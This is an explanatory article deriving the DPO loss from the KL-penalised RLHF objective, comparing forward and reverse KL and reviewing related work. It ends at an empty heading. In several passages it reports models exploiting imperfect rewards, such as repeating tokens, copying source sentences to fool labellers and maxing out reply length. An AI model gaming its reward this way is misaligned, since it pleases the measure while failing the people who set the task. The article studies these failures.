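# Direct Preference Optimization and the reverse KL constraint

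## What DPO starts from: preferences, a reference model and a KL penalty

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) adjusts a language model so that it produces the kinds of response people prefer. It trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one labeled. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. RLHF fits a separate model of human preferences, then trains the language model by trial and error to score well under that model. DPO replaces both steps with a single classification loss on the pairs.

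The two methods share the same objective, which rewards good responses and penalises movement away from a fixed earlier version of the model, called the reference model. The objective measures that movement with the reverse Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. DPO's loss follows from this objective by algebra, so it rests on the same assumptions.

### A language model as a policy

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives the probability of the response as a whole. For a prompt x and a response y made of the tokens t₁ to tₙ:

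π(y|x) = π(t₁|x) × π(t₂|x, t₁) × … × π(tₙ|x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here the situation is the prompt and the action is the whole response. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that a policy in traditional reinforcement learning starts out random, whereas RLHF starts from a pretrained model that already has many abilities. Changing that model risks losing some of them.

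Pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, teaches a model to continue text, so it may not answer a question it is given. In Lambert's example, a pretrained model may follow "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) addresses this by training the model to imitate good responses. Developers collect prompts paired with such responses, and training raises the probability that the model gives to each token of those responses. The data contain only good examples and don't show whether one acceptable answer is better than another.

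### From comparisons to rewards

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, where the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose".

People find it easier to compare pieces of text than to score them out of ten, though scores might seem more informative. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried scores in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. People struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers, and their scores drifted during training as they adjusted to the model's changing output. Comparisons are still noisy. When the task was to pick the most positive of four continuations of a story, two of the paper's authors agreed about 62% of the time and two hired labellers about 38%. Picking at random would give 25%.

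With labels this noisy, it makes sense to model the probability of a preference instead of treating each label as a fact. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends on the difference in rewards:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

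The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A reward gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 4 gives 0.98. The gap is the logarithm of the odds that one response is preferred to the other, so rewards have a definite unit even though nobody observes them directly.

The preference probabilities depend only on differences in reward, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a given prompt leaves them unchanged. The derivation of DPO's loss relies on this property. Because the model assigns each response a single reward, it cannot represent a group of people who mostly prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

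### The three stages of RLHF

The standard early recipe is that of InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose methods ChatGPT inherited. Lambert gives its rough dimensions.

1. **Supervised fine-tuning**, on about 10,000 examples.
2. **Reward modelling**, on 33,000 prompts. The SFT model generates several responses to each prompt and people compare them. Developers then train a reward model, which is a language model with an extra final layer that outputs one number.
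3. **Reinforcement learning**, on 31,000 prompts. The SFT model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the policy toward responses with higher scores.

The loss in the second stage comes directly from the Bradley-Terry model. For each pair it is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigns to the person's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred response 1 higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores the preferred response 1 lower.

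The third stage is harder because generating text means picking discrete tokens, a step that has no derivative, so ordinary gradient descent cannot pass the reward back through it. Reinforcement learning instead samples responses and makes the better ones more probable. When DPO appeared, the usual algorithm for this was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO).

In each round of PPO, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. Another network, the value model, estimates at each token how much reward to expect from there on. A token's advantage is the reward received minus the reward expected. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest, usually with several gradient steps on the same batch. It also clips these changes. With a clip setting of 0.2, there is no gain from raising the probability of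 a token with a positive advantage beyond 1.2 times what it was when the policy generated the batch.

Unlike the KL penalty, which measures the policy's divergence from the same fixed reference for the whole run, this clipping only restrains the policy relative to where it was one batch ago. It therefore allows any amount of drift over thousands of batches.

All this takes a lot of computation and memory. PPO keeps four large models running: the policy and the value model, which are being trained, plus the reference model and the reward model. It must also generate new text throughout training. Ziegler and colleagues used at most 60,000 human labels per task but had the policy generate two million responses per run. Later algorithms such as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drop the value model but still need to sample responses.

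A complicated system also has more ways to go wrong. In one of Ziegler and colleagues' runs, a bug flipped the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, which trained the model to write fluent English that would get the worst possible ratings. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon produced only that, whatever the prompt. Nobody noticed until training had finished, because the researchers were asleep. DPO removes the reward model, the value model and the sampling, and keeps only the policy and the reference model.

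### The objective, and why it has a penalty

Written out, the third stage looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

Here E is an average over prompts x from the dataset and responses y from the policy itself. The reference policy π_ref is usually the SFT model, and β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. In practice PPO works with a version for single responses, in which the policy receives

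r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made a response ten times as probable as it was under the reference model. The KL term deducts 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23, from its reward. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward gap of 0.23 corresponds to a preference of 56% to 44%, so at this β even a slight preference is enough to offset the penalty for a tenfold rise in probability. If training has made a response less probable, the logarithm is negative and the KL term adds to the reward.

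The KL penalty is older than RLHF on language models. It comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which a system seeks reward but is penalised for departing from a default behaviour. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied it to a network that had learned to write melodies from 30,000 songs, but 63% of whose notes were part of an overlong run of the same note. The researchers wrote a reward based on rules of music theory. They knew these rules didn't fully capture what makes a tune pleasant, so they also penalised the KL divergence from the original network. The excessive repetition almost disappeared, and listeners clearly preferred the new melodies. A comparison model trained on the rules alone lost what the original had learned from the songs. The original network gave each of its notes a probability of about 0.026, the same as it would give on average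 to notes picked at random from the 38 options.

The same paper gives an example of how a network can exploit an imperfect reward. In a second experiment, the network wrote chemical formulas for drug-like molecules, and the researchers saw that it could collect reward by repeating "N" or writing a long string of carbon atoms. They responded by amending the reward, which suggests they did not expect the KL penalty to prevent every exploit of this kind.

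Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) next applied the penalty to dialogue in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They trained chatbots on signs of enjoyment in people's replies, such as positive sentiment and laughter, plus a small reward for asking questions. Without the penalty, the bot asked a question every turn and made every reply the maximum length, using phrases like "where did you say to me?" The bot trained with the penalty wrote plausible and rather cheerful English. On a seven-point scale, people rated it 3.24 for fluency and 3.42 for diversity, compared with 2.36 and 2.20 for the bot trained without the penalty. The penalty prevented damage, but the penalised bots were rated no higher in quality than the pretrained model they had started from, though they drew warmer reactions. The researchers attributed the lack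 of improvement in quality to the rewards.

Their paper also splits the penalty into two parts:

−KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log π_ref(y|x)] + H(π)

The first term is high when the reference model gives the policy's responses high probability, so it favours realistic text. The second, H, is the policy's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability, so it favours variety. These terms match the two reasons Rafailov and colleagues give for the penalty: a reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was fitted to, and a policy trained only to maximise reward may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Both terms are needed. One variant in *Sequence Tutor* had the first term but no entropy term, and its optimal policy always chose the same action.

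Ziegler and colleagues added the penalty to what became the standard recipe. They fitted a reward model to human comparisons, then used PPO to train a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 against it. In their appendix, a policy trained on a sentiment reward with no penalty produced "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", and using only an entropy bonus instead also produced gibberish. When they trained the model with the penalty and 5,000 human comparisons, labellers preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for sentiment.

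Their best summarisation model copied whole sentences from the source, 98% of the time on news articles and 71% on Reddit posts. Labellers nonetheless preferred its summaries to human-written ones, by 84% to 16% on the news articles. The researchers suspected that some labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. A KL penalty does little to prevent this sort of error. The reference model already copied occasionally, so the policy could exploit the labellers' shortcut without producing text that was improbable under the reference. The penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference, but it doesn't correct a reward that is wrong for outputs the reference already produces.

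According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations in 2026 still use the reverse KL penalty. But many recipes for training reasoning models omit it. These recipes often replace the learned reward model with an automatic check of the final answer, which does not become less accurate as the policy drifts, so at least one of the two reasons for the penalty is weaker in those cases.

### The two directions of KL

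For two probability distributions p and q over responses, the KL divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y))

with the sum running over all responses y. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, and so there are two ways to compare a policy with its reference. The reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), averages over the trained policy's responses. The forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the reference's. Chan, Silva and colleagues (2021), in *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization*, use the names in the same way, with the learned distribution first in the reverse direction, although the fixed distribution in their work is a target built from estimated rewards and not a reference model.

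A prompt with only two possible responses is enough to show the difference.

| Reference | Policy | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | 0.69 | infinite |
| (1, 0) | (0.9, 0.1) | infinite | 0.11 |

In the first row, the reverse KL is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or 0.37. The forward KL swaps the two distributions, which gives 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or 0.51. The two values are still fairly close.

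The two divergences differ in the second row, where the policy never produces one of the two responses. The forward KL is infinite because the reference still produces that response half the time, while the policy gives it zero probability. The reverse KL is only 0.69 because it averages over what the policy produces, so the missing response affects it only through the extra probability on the other one. That is surprisingly small for a penalty that is supposed to preserve variety, given that the policy has lost half of the reference's behaviour.

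The third row shows the opposite case, where the policy puts a tenth of its probability on a response that the reference never gives. The reverse KL is infinite, while the forward KL is only 0.11. Reverse KL therefore penalizes a policy heavily for adding responses that the reference doesn't give, but fairly lightly for dropping ones that it does. Real language models give every token at least a tiny probability, so in practice the infinite values become very large ones, but the pattern is the same.

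The two directions of KL also require different samples to measure. Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so the divergence has to be estimated from responses sampled from the first distribution in the formula. For forward KL, that is the reference model, which never changes, so a developer can generate the responses once and reuse them. For reverse KL, it is the policy being trained, so the samples become more out of date with each update. PPO generates new responses throughout training and can estimate reverse KL by averaging log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over them. DPO does not sample from the policy during training. It uses stored pairs, which come from the reference model in Rafailov and colleagues' basic recipe, so measuring the reverse KL of a DPO run requires generating new responses from the policy.

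## Deriving the DPO loss

PPO searches by trial and error for the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty. That policy also has an exact formula in terms of the reward and the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues obtained the DPO loss by solving this formula for the reward and putting the result into the Bradley-Terry model.

### The best policy for a given reward

Take a single prompt x. The full objective is an average over prompts, so a policy that can set its probabilities separately for each prompt maximises the average by doing as well as possible on each one. For this prompt the objective is

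J(π) = Σ π(y|x) [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]

with the sum running over all responses y. Taking −β outside the sum gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y|x) [log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β]

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), it can move inside the other logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)) )

This is almost a KL divergence between π and the expression in the denominator. The only obstacle is that the denominators don't add up to 1 across responses, so they are not yet a probability distribution. Dividing them by their total makes them one. Call the total Z(x) and the resulting distribution π*:

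Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The denominator in J is therefore Z(x) π*(y|x). Splitting the logarithm, and using the fact that the probabilities in π add up to 1, gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y|x) log(π(y|x)/π*(y|x)) + β log Z(x) = −β KL(π‖π*) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) depends on the reference model, the reward and β, but not on π, so training can change only the first term. That term reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π*. The target policy π* is therefore the unique best policy, and its score is β log Z(x). The argument requires β to be positive and Z(x) to be finite.

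The original objective penalises the policy's reverse KL divergence from the reference model. Maximising that objective is equivalent to minimising a second reverse KL divergence, the policy's divergence from π*.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference policy gives them probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), their rewards are (0, 1, 2), and β is 1. Multiplying each probability by exp(r) gives 0.6, 0.815 and 0.739, which add up to Z = 2.154. Dividing by Z gives a target policy of about (0.28, 0.38, 0.34). Its score is log Z, or 0.77. The unchanged reference policy would score 0.5. A policy that always gives the highest-reward response has a reward of 2 and a penalty of log 10, so it would score −0.30.

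The formula is older than DPO. Ziegler and colleagues worked out the optimal policy in a test where the reward was a known sentiment classifier, and compared their PPO runs with it. They gave no derivation. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) noted this in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* and supplied a proof like the one above. Rafailov and colleagues also credit Peters and Schaal (2007) and Peng and colleagues (2019), who used similar exponential weights in reinforcement learning for control tasks. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restate the result and cite Levine's 2018 review of control as inference, a field that treats choosing good actions as a problem of estimating probabilities.

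Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. On this reading, training a model on preferences means defining a target and approximating it, and either step can go wrong even if the other is done well. RLHF and DPO have the same target but approximate it differently.

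### Why Z(x) blocks the direct route

Given a formula for π*, the obvious plan is to train the policy to match it. For each response, the log-probability should be

log π_ref(y|x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

Given a reward model, the first two terms are easy to calculate, but Z(x) isn't, because it sums over every possible response. Ziegler and colleagues' model had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there were about 10¹¹³ possible continuations even at the 24-token length they used.

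Z(x) is hard to estimate by sampling. It is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses, so a developer could estimate it by averaging over a sample of them. But the exponential lets a few rare responses with very high rewards dominate the average. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculated in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that if rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β is 0.1, a reasonable estimate takes about 10⁴⁰ samples. In that case, nearly all of the average comes from responses with rewards around ten standard deviations above the mean, which no feasible sample would include.

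Their own method makes Z(x) computable by replacing each response's reward with its quantile, the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher. If the original rewards are continuous, the quantiles of the reference model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Z is then β(exp(1/β) − 1) for every prompt, or about 2,200 at β = 0.1. The policy can therefore learn from single scored responses instead of pairs. On LeetCode programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way had an average pass rate of 32.7%, compared with 30.2% after DPO and 20.9% before either. However, the method needs a reward for each response, and the developer has to generate and score reference responses in advance, whereas DPO eliminates Z(x) using only the labelled pairs.

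### Solving for the reward

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* gives

log π*(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

This doesn't look like progress, since Z(x) is still there. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt. They therefore have the same Z(x):

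r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)
= [β log(π*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) + β log Z(x)] − [β log(π*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) + β log Z(x)]
= β log(π*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))

Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of a preference in terms of two policies, with no reward and no Z(x):

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( β log(π*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) )

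The target policy π* is unknown, but the labels are evidence about it. The last step puts the policy in training, π, in place of π* and looks for the π that makes the observed labels most probable. As with a reward model, that means minimising the average negative logarithm of the probability of each label. The result is the DPO loss:

L(π) = −E[ log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ) ]

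Here E is an average over the preference pairs in the dataset. The quantity β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is the policy's implicit reward for a response, and the difference inside σ is the margin. Reducing the loss increases the margin, and the gradient gives the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly.

Each pair requires four log-probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference model. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one. The margin is 0.1 × (log 2 + log 2), or 0.14. The implied chance that a person prefers y_w is 53%, and the loss is 0.63.

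Minimising this loss leads back to π* if labels are unlimited and the policy is flexible enough to fit every pair. Suppose people prefer one response to another with probability p, while the policy's margin implies a probability of q. Over many labels, the average loss for that pair is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is lowest when q equals p. The policy that minimises the loss therefore has margins equal to the true reward gaps, so its implicit reward equals the true reward plus a constant for each prompt. Because the policy's probabilities add up to 1, that constant is −β log Z(x), and the policy is π*.

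The three-response example confirms this. The log-ratios of the target policy to the reference are

log(0.279/0.6) = −0.77, log(0.379/0.3) = 0.23, log(0.343/0.1) = 1.23

Each value is 1 higher than the one before, which matches the gaps between the true rewards. The values equal the true rewards minus log Z.

Rafailov and colleagues show that the same cancellation works when people rank several responses. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings, treats a ranking as a series of choices, first of the best response overall, then of the best of those left, and so on. The probability of each choice is exp(r) for the chosen response divided by the sum of exp(r) over the responses still available. Z(x) contributes the same factor to the top and bottom of each fraction, so it drops out. It would not drop out if people compared responses to different prompts, because the loss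 would then contain the difference between two values of β log Z.

### Rewards that differ by a function of the prompt

Dropping Z(x) might seem to lose information about the reward. Rafailov and colleagues show that neither the preferences nor the best policy depends on what is lost. They call two rewards r and r′ equivalent if

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x)

for some function f of the prompt alone. This sorts all possible rewards into classes, and two lemmas describe what the members of a class have in common.

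By Lemma 1, equivalent rewards produce the same preference probabilities, so no number of comparisons can show which reward in an equivalence class is the true one.

Equivalent rewards have the same target policy (Lemma 2). Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) by exp(f(x)/β) for every response. It multiplies Z(x) by the same factor, so π* doesn't change. The ambiguity that comparisons leave in the reward therefore doesn't affect the policy.

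By Theorem 1, if β is positive and the reference model gives every response nonzero probability, every class contains a reward of the form β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) for some policy π. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward in the class produces this reward. The subtracted term depends only on the prompt, so the new reward is still in the class, and by the formula above it equals β log(π*/π_ref).

Each class contains only one reward of this form. If two policies π and π′ have implicit rewards that differ by f(x), then π′ equals π multiplied by exp(f(x)/β). Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so f(x) must be zero. In the example, the rewards (0, 1, 2), (10, 11, 12) and (−0.77, 0.23, 1.23) are all in one class. DPO represents the last one, because multiplying the reference probabilities by exp(r) gives numbers that already add up to 1.

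Rafailov and colleagues write that DPO involves no "loss of generality", meaning that the log-ratios of some policy can describe any pattern of preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward can. But the theorem covers every conceivable policy, so it doesn't show that a particular neural network can represent the right one, or that a particular dataset is enough to find it.

The theorem also implies that implicit rewards are only meaningful for comparing answers to the same prompt. Suppose the implicit reward is 1.2 for an answer to one prompt and 0.5 for an answer to another. This doesn't mean that the first answer is better, because the implicit reward leaves out β log Z(x), which depends on the prompt.

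The choice between equivalent rewards can affect PPO in practice. Rafailov and colleagues argue that leaving out the normalising term, β log Z(x), doesn't change the optimal policy but can make PPO's updates noisier. A value model can make up for this, though it may be hard to train.

### Reaching the log-ratio without RLHF

The derivation above starts from the RLHF objective. *Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) justifies the same log-ratio in a different way. It takes a reference policy and a target policy as given, and assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with a score of β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)). People then tend to prefer the response with the higher ratio of target probability to reference probability. The paper proves that under this condition the log-ratio is the only form of reward, up to a constant, for which fitting the preferences recovers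 the target policy. For example, if β is 1 and the reward is log π, training leads to a policy proportional to π*/π_ref, which reflects the change from the reference to the target, instead of to π* itself.

They also give a recipe for data that meet the condition. The preferred responses come from the reference policy, and the rejected ones from a third policy proportional to

π_ref(y) × (π_ref(y)/π*(y))^β

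This policy differs from the reference in the opposite direction from the target. In the three-response example, it would be about (0.83, 0.15, 0.02). Nobody has to judge the responses, because the label only shows which policy produced each one.

Won and colleagues tested DPO and four alternative losses on synthetic data of this kind, and DPO came closest to the target policy. This result supports the theorem but provides little evidence about human preferences, because the data met the condition by construction. They also found that preferences in real instruction-following datasets fitted their description better than the simpler idea that people prefer whatever the target policy makes more probable.

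When human labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the condition always holds with the closed-form solution π* as the target. The theorem is more informative when a developer has a particular target and builds the pairs to reach it, for example by using a stronger and a weaker model.

### What the equivalence with RLHF assumes

DPO and RLHF arrive at the same policy if four things are true.

1. People's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Standard RLHF also assumes this when it fits a reward model, so the assumption can fail for both methods.
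2. The policy class contains π*. The policy class is the set of policies that the network can represent with some setting of its parameters.
3. The dataset has enough labels on every response that matters. In the three-response example, comparisons between only the first two responses would fix the ratio of their probabilities but leave the third free, so a policy of about (0.04, 0.06, 0.90) would fit as well as the target does.
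4. Training reaches the minimum of the loss. This can ask for very large changes. At β = 0.1, matching a reward gap of 1 means making the preferred response about 22,000 times more probable relative to the rejected one than it was under the reference model.

Full optimisation is only desirable when there are enough labels to show how often people disagree. If each pair has just one label, the loss on that pair keeps falling however large the margin grows, as if everyone would prefer the same response, even if people would really split 73% to 27%. Training a flexible policy to the minimum on such data would overshoot π*.

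### When the policy class does not contain the target

A language model has billions of parameters, but there are vastly more possible prompts and responses. Some sets of probabilities therefore can't be produced by any setting of the parameters, and π* may be one of them.

RLHF and DPO can favour different policies when the model cannot represent π*. The identity J(π) = −β KL(π‖π*) + β log Z(x) holds for every policy, so if the reward model is accurate and the optimisation succeeds, RLHF finds the policy with the lowest reverse KL divergence from π*, averaged over prompts, among those the model can represent. The DPO loss instead measures how well the policy predicts the labels on the pairs in the dataset. If the model can represent π*, then π* is best by both standards.

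Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, analyse what DPO finds in that case. Statisticians call an estimation problem misspecified when the truth lies outside the set of candidates. Each pair of responses has a true preference probability and one implied by the policy. With unlimited data, DPO minimises the KL divergence between the two, summed over pairs and weighted by how often each pair appears in the dataset. If some policy fits every pair, the weights don't matter. Otherwise DPO has to trade errors on some pairs against errors on others, so the result depends on which comparisons the developer collected.

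Their example has three responses with rewards of (2, 3, 1), so the second is the best. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to

(exp(θ), exp(−θ), 1)

Training starts from θ = 0, where the three responses are equally likely. Raising θ makes the first response more likely and the second less likely, and lowering it does the reverse. Under the true rewards, both should become more likely relative to the third, but no value of θ achieves this.

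Suppose that nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses. People prefer the first, and DPO can only fit this by raising θ. With β set to 1 for illustration, the loss is lowest at about θ = 1, which gives a policy of (0.67, 0.09, 0.24). The best response has become the least likely, and the average reward has fallen from 2 to 1.85. If people had the same preferences but nearly all the comparisons were between the first and second responses, the loss would be lowest at about θ = −0.5. The policy would then be (0.19, 0.51, 0.31) and the average reward 2.20.

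RLHF with the true rewards, the same one-parameter policy and the same β would settle at about (0.09, 0.66, 0.25), with an average reward of 2.42. The average reward could not have fallen below 2, which is the reference policy's average. The reference policy is always an option and incurs no penalty, so any policy that beats it on the penalised objective must have at least as high an average reward.

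The failure comes from the limited policy class together with the uneven mix of pairs. None of the usual explanations for a bad DPO run applies here, because the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and are unlimited in number, the reference policy gives each response probability 1/3, and the loss reaches its minimum.

However, a one-parameter policy is an extreme case, and Gopalan and colleagues' general analysis assumes that β is much greater than 1, which keeps the policy close to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues used a default β of 0.1. The example proves that the failure is possible, but not that it is common or large in real models.

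Gopalan and colleagues also propose a remedy, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset to account for parts of the true reward that the policy cannot express. An additional penalty pushes these numbers toward combinations that would leave the RLHF solution unchanged, at least when the policy stays close to the reference. In the example, the numbers could account for people preferring the first response to the third without making the first more probable at the expense of the second.

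In one experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The model answered 25.4% correctly before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When the training pairs came from MMLU-Pro, the scores were 46.6% for DPO and 52.0% for AuxDPO. In further tests on small models, AuxDPO had a considerable advantage when only the last layer or a small add-on was trainable. This fits the misspecification account, since those policies are the least expressive.

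The accuracy gains are weaker evidence about the cause, because two other variants of DPO, IPO and DPOP, reached 31.7% and 32.6% in the UltraFeedback test without AuxDPO's correction. Some of DPO's shortfall there may therefore have other causes.

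## What policy the reverse KL penalty asks for

Dividing the target policy's probability for one response by its probability for another cancels Z(x). For any two responses a and b to the same prompt,

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

The left side is the odds of a against b under the target policy. They equal the odds under the reference model multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward gap and β. With perfect training, PPO and DPO would both reach these odds, so the formula helps separate the effects of the objective from those of imperfect training.

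### What the odds formula implies

If the reference model gives a response zero probability, so does the target policy, however high the reward. Real models rarely give exactly zero, but very improbable responses are still at a disadvantage. Suppose one response is 10³⁰ times less probable than another under the reference model. At β = 0.1, it needs a reward 6.9 higher to be equally probable under the target policy, so people would have to prefer it by 1,000 to 1.

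When two responses have the same reward, the exponential factor is 1, so the target policy keeps the reference policy's odds between them for any value of β.

Each extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds by exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1, 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) give an example in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* with β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward one about 10⁴³ times more probable.

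As β falls, nearly all the probability therefore moves to the response with the highest reward. In the three-response example from the derivation, this happens quickly:

| | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Target, β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Target, β = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| Target, β = 0.1 | under 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |

The penalty does little to prevent this, because reverse KL increases only slightly when a policy drops responses. A policy that always gives the best response has a reverse KL of log 10, or about 2.3. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.23, while the average reward rises from 0.5 to 2.

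A real answer has many tokens, so the reference may give any exact text a probability as low as e⁻¹⁰⁰. Always producing that one text would incur a KL penalty of 100β, or 10 units of reward at β = 0.1. But the odds formula also applies to groups of responses that share a reward, such as all the wordings of one answer. If a tenth of the reference's responses give the best answer in some wording, putting all probability on that group incurs a penalty of only 0.23, as before. The target policy can therefore keep varied wording while losing nearly all variety of content.

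*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that a KL penalty prevents collapse. The proof relies on the fact that if the reference gives every response some probability, so does the target policy. This guarantees very little. In the last row of the table, the two inferior responses are still possible, but together they appear about once in 7,000 tries.

### How a small β treats disagreement

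Under the Bradley-Terry model, exp(r(a) − r(b)) is the odds that a person prefers a to b. If a share p of people prefer a, the odds formula becomes

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] × [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β)

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, use an equivalent formula to show what happens when people disagree. They put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, which means raising the preference odds to a power between 10 and 100. If the reference finds a and b equally likely, the target policy gives a this often:

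| Share of people who prefer a | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

At β = 1, the policy reproduces the split in the population. At β = 0.1, the policy almost never produces b, even though a fifth of people prefer it. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on how best to reduce income inequality, in which four options get 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the vote. With a neutral reference and β = 0.1, the target policy would choose the most popular option 99.996% of the time.

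Training can also remove harmless variation, such as the choice between two synonyms that people like about equally. How much it removes depends on β and on how near the tie is. A 51% preference moves the policy from 50% to only 60% at β = 0.1, which keeps much of the variety, but to about 98% at β = 0.01, which removes most of it.

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty, even though a stronger penalty keeps the policy closer to the reference and usually more varied. They point out that β multiplies both parts of the penalty, the term for realistic text and the entropy term. A developer who lowers β so that the policy can move away from the reference therefore also weakens the entropy term, which is the only term that rewards variety.

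Their alternative, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), gives the entropy term its own coefficient α and leaves β on the other term. The target policy becomes proportional to

π_ref(y|x)^(β/α) × exp(r(x, y)/α)

With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the three-response example gives probabilities of about (0.10, 0.26, 0.64) instead of putting 0.9999 on the best response. But the policy now raises the reference's probabilities to the power of 0.1, so the reference does less to keep the text fluent. Slocum and colleagues found that quality fell when α was much larger than β, and that intermediate settings worked best.

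Sharpening the majority view can also be useful. Raters disagree on 37% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations that Slocum and colleagues used for training, and much of this disagreement is probably noise. If 80% of labels favour a correct answer and the rest are mistakes, a policy that gives the correct answer 80% of the time reproduces the mistakes. A small β then works like a majority vote. However, the Bradley-Terry model does not distinguish raters' mistakes from differences in their values, so a small β sharpens the majority view in both cases.

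### Two equally good answers

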